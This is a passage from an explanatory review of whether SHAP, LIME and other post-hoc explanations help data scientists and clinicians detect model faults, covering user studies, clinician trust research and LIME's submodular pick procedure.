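Data scientists can miss faults even when an explanation makes them visible. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP's plots, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each column and so needs no post-hoc explanation.

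The researchers built six problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. They then asked questions that directed attention to the problems, such as how age was related to income. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem.

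Two of the problems could be found with little help from the plots. Ten of the 11 participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to suggest improvements. The other four problems were in the data itself.

| Problem in the data | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
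| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

These add up to 11 successes in 44 chances. Yet when participants rated how confident they were that they understood the plots, the average was 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with the plot and concluded, "All's good!" The agreement proved little, because both used the same faulty data.

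Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence in the model but did not significantly change whether they thought it was ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment, and few mentioned any suspicions. SHAP users read their plots less accurately than GAM users.

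The study shows that a data scientist may study a SHAP plot, feel confident about it and still miss an obvious fault. Since everyone had one of the two tools, it can't show whether the plots were better or worse than no plots.

### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation shows how a model behaves, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The study compared five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors but not SHAP, on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income.

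In one task, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and its output, and predicted the output for an altered version. They made each set of predictions first without explanations and then with them. The researchers chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them and students couldn't succeed just by working out the right answer themselves.

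| Data | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME, in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 70.7% | +11.3 | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME's result for tabular data was the only significant improvement among the ten combinations of method and data, with a p-value of 0.014. It wouldn't pass a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, so it is promising but not conclusive. LIME may still help with text, because the interval for reviews is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

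In one review, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but changed to negative when the researchers replaced that word and two others. LIME had included all three words in its explanation, with weights below 0.04 in magnitude and a constant of 0.91. A student could go wrong here because those numbers gave no reason to expect that the changes would reverse the prediction.

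The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received some of the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although it clearly helped with only one. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. For the reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

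In a more active task that Galinkin describes, participants edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its prediction, while keeping the opinion clear to a human reader. LIME's explanations didn't help them. They did significantly better with the weights of a single linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT's predictions in general. People may therefore learn more about a model's general behavior from one overall summary than from many explanations of single predictions.

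### Faults that nobody suspects

In the newsgroup and income studies, the tasks directed people towards the faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people are not warned about a fault. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that a classifier relied on one of these signals by adding the signal to other images and checking that more than 85% of predictions switched to the associated class.

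The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false signals. The study tested three kinds of explanation, none of them LIME or SHAP. SmoothGrad produces a map of important pixels, TCAV measures how much a chosen concept (such as stripes) matters, and influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

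| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, because people didn't clearly reject the faulty classifier. This seems slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad. It lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 but left the sound classifier's at 4, so the maps gave people some useful information. Still, a rating of 3 wouldn't necessarily stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

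The researchers also compared the maps without human judges. Four gradient-based methods generally highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the classifier relied on it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier ignored it, which could cause false alarms. This problem may be smaller for LIME and SHAP, since a tag should score close to zero if hiding it never changes the output. None of the four gradient-based methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

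*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown false signals. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. However, a person who doesn't know what to look for may still miss information that a score can detect.

### Clinicians' trust, agreement and decisions

Studies of doctors measure several things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much doctors believe in the model, agreement is how often they adopt its answer, and accuracy is how often their final decision is right.

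Suppose a doctor and a model each give the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases, but disagree in 30. Each is right in 15 of those 30. If SHAP plots lead the doctor to switch to the model's answer in 20 of the disagreements, ten where the model is right and ten where it is wrong, agreement rises from 70 to 90 cases, but the doctor is still right in only 80. A useful plot would lead the doctor to switch mainly when the model is right.

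Many studies measure only trust or preference. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists said that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in the model's predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this an early survey, not a clinical validation. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) collected ten clinicians' opinions of SHAP and two alternatives. Such opinions, like the ophthalmologists' choices between drawings, can help designers but don't show whether diagnoses improve.

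In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many cardiovascular professionals felt that SHAP's explanations matched their experience, which may be one reason why clinicians like it. One said that a particular blood test was the factor they "would have guessed at first glance". Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was, though a short explanation usually cleared up such confusion. Clinicians who judge a plot by their expectations may dismiss one that correctly reveals an unexpected fault.

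*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which clinicians saw a model's result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Their acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation and correlated with trust and satisfaction. This is good evidence that a SHAP plot is more persuasive with a clinical explanation. But greater acceptance only benefits patients if the model's advice is right, or if clinicians can still reject it when it is wrong.

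Most evidence on how explanations affect decisions comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review of several methods, reports that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, while four found no significant change in accuracy.

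Some of these improvements are small or hard to attribute to the explanations. In one study, showing similar examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps, but the predictions may have helped more than the maps. A fair test has to compare doctors who see predictions and explanations with doctors who see the same predictions alone.

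DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with the help of AI. The study found that adding explanations to a recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations, perhaps because people find explanations too persuasive. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied sonographers, say that the role of explanations in clinical decisions is poorly understood. There is much stronger evidence that SHAP plots raise clinicians' trust than that they improve diagnoses.

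### What has to be true for a fault to show

In the successful experiments, people had some reason to suspect a fault or could recognise it immediately, as with "Posting". People who suspect a fault can also choose suitable images. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to explain images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal.

When a developer already suspects a particular fault, a direct test is often better than a picture. If they suspect that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, they can add the tag to images that lack it and count how many predictions change. LIME and SHAP would then be useful mainly for raising the suspicion in the first place, but the evidence that they help is weakest for that task.

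The fault also has to be visible in the chosen units. Snow and single words were visible, as were the identification codes on scanned documents when LIME used text boxes as units. A blurred background is more like the sepia tone of the "retro" photographs, which no single patch contains.

Finally, someone has to look at enough cases to come across the fault. If 2% of a hospital's images have a tag, ten random images have only an 18% chance of including one, and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. People rarely have time to study that many explanations, so it matters which ones they see.

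### Choosing cases with submodular pick

Submodular pick is LIME's procedure for selecting a small number of explanations that together cover the important units. It first explains every candidate input and puts the results in a table W, where Wᵢⱼ is the magnitude of unit j's weight in explanation i. Each unit then gets an overall importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of explanations V is the total importance of all the units that appear in at least one of them:

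$$c(V) = \sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V} I_j$$

Suppose the candidates are three messages with the following invented weights.

| Message | "Posting" | "Host" | "faith" | "Re" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A and B each cover 1.7, and C covers 0.9. If the user has time for two messages, the procedure selects A first. B would then add nothing, because its words already appear in A's explanation, so the procedure selects C. Selecting the two messages with the largest weights would have shown the user "Posting" and "Host" twice.

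Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, so the procedure adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The procedure is named after submodularity, the property behind the guarantee, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set within it.

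Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the procedure with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. These features were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest most often when using LIME with submodular pick, and the advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight, which real users may not do.

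The procedure saves people time but still takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 altered copies per explanation, choosing from 1,000 messages takes five million runs of the classifier. The procedure can also miss a rare fault, since a word that affects only a few predictions has low overall importance and may not appear until late in the selection. A user who worries about rare faults should add some cases where the model was wrong or unusually confident.

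The procedure is harder to apply to images, because a word can recur in many messages but a superpixel belongs to one photograph. It would need a way to match similar superpixels, such as patches of snow, across photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing features such as colour histograms, but left this for later work. In the wolf and husky experiment, they selected the ten photographs themselves, including both of the revealing mistakes.
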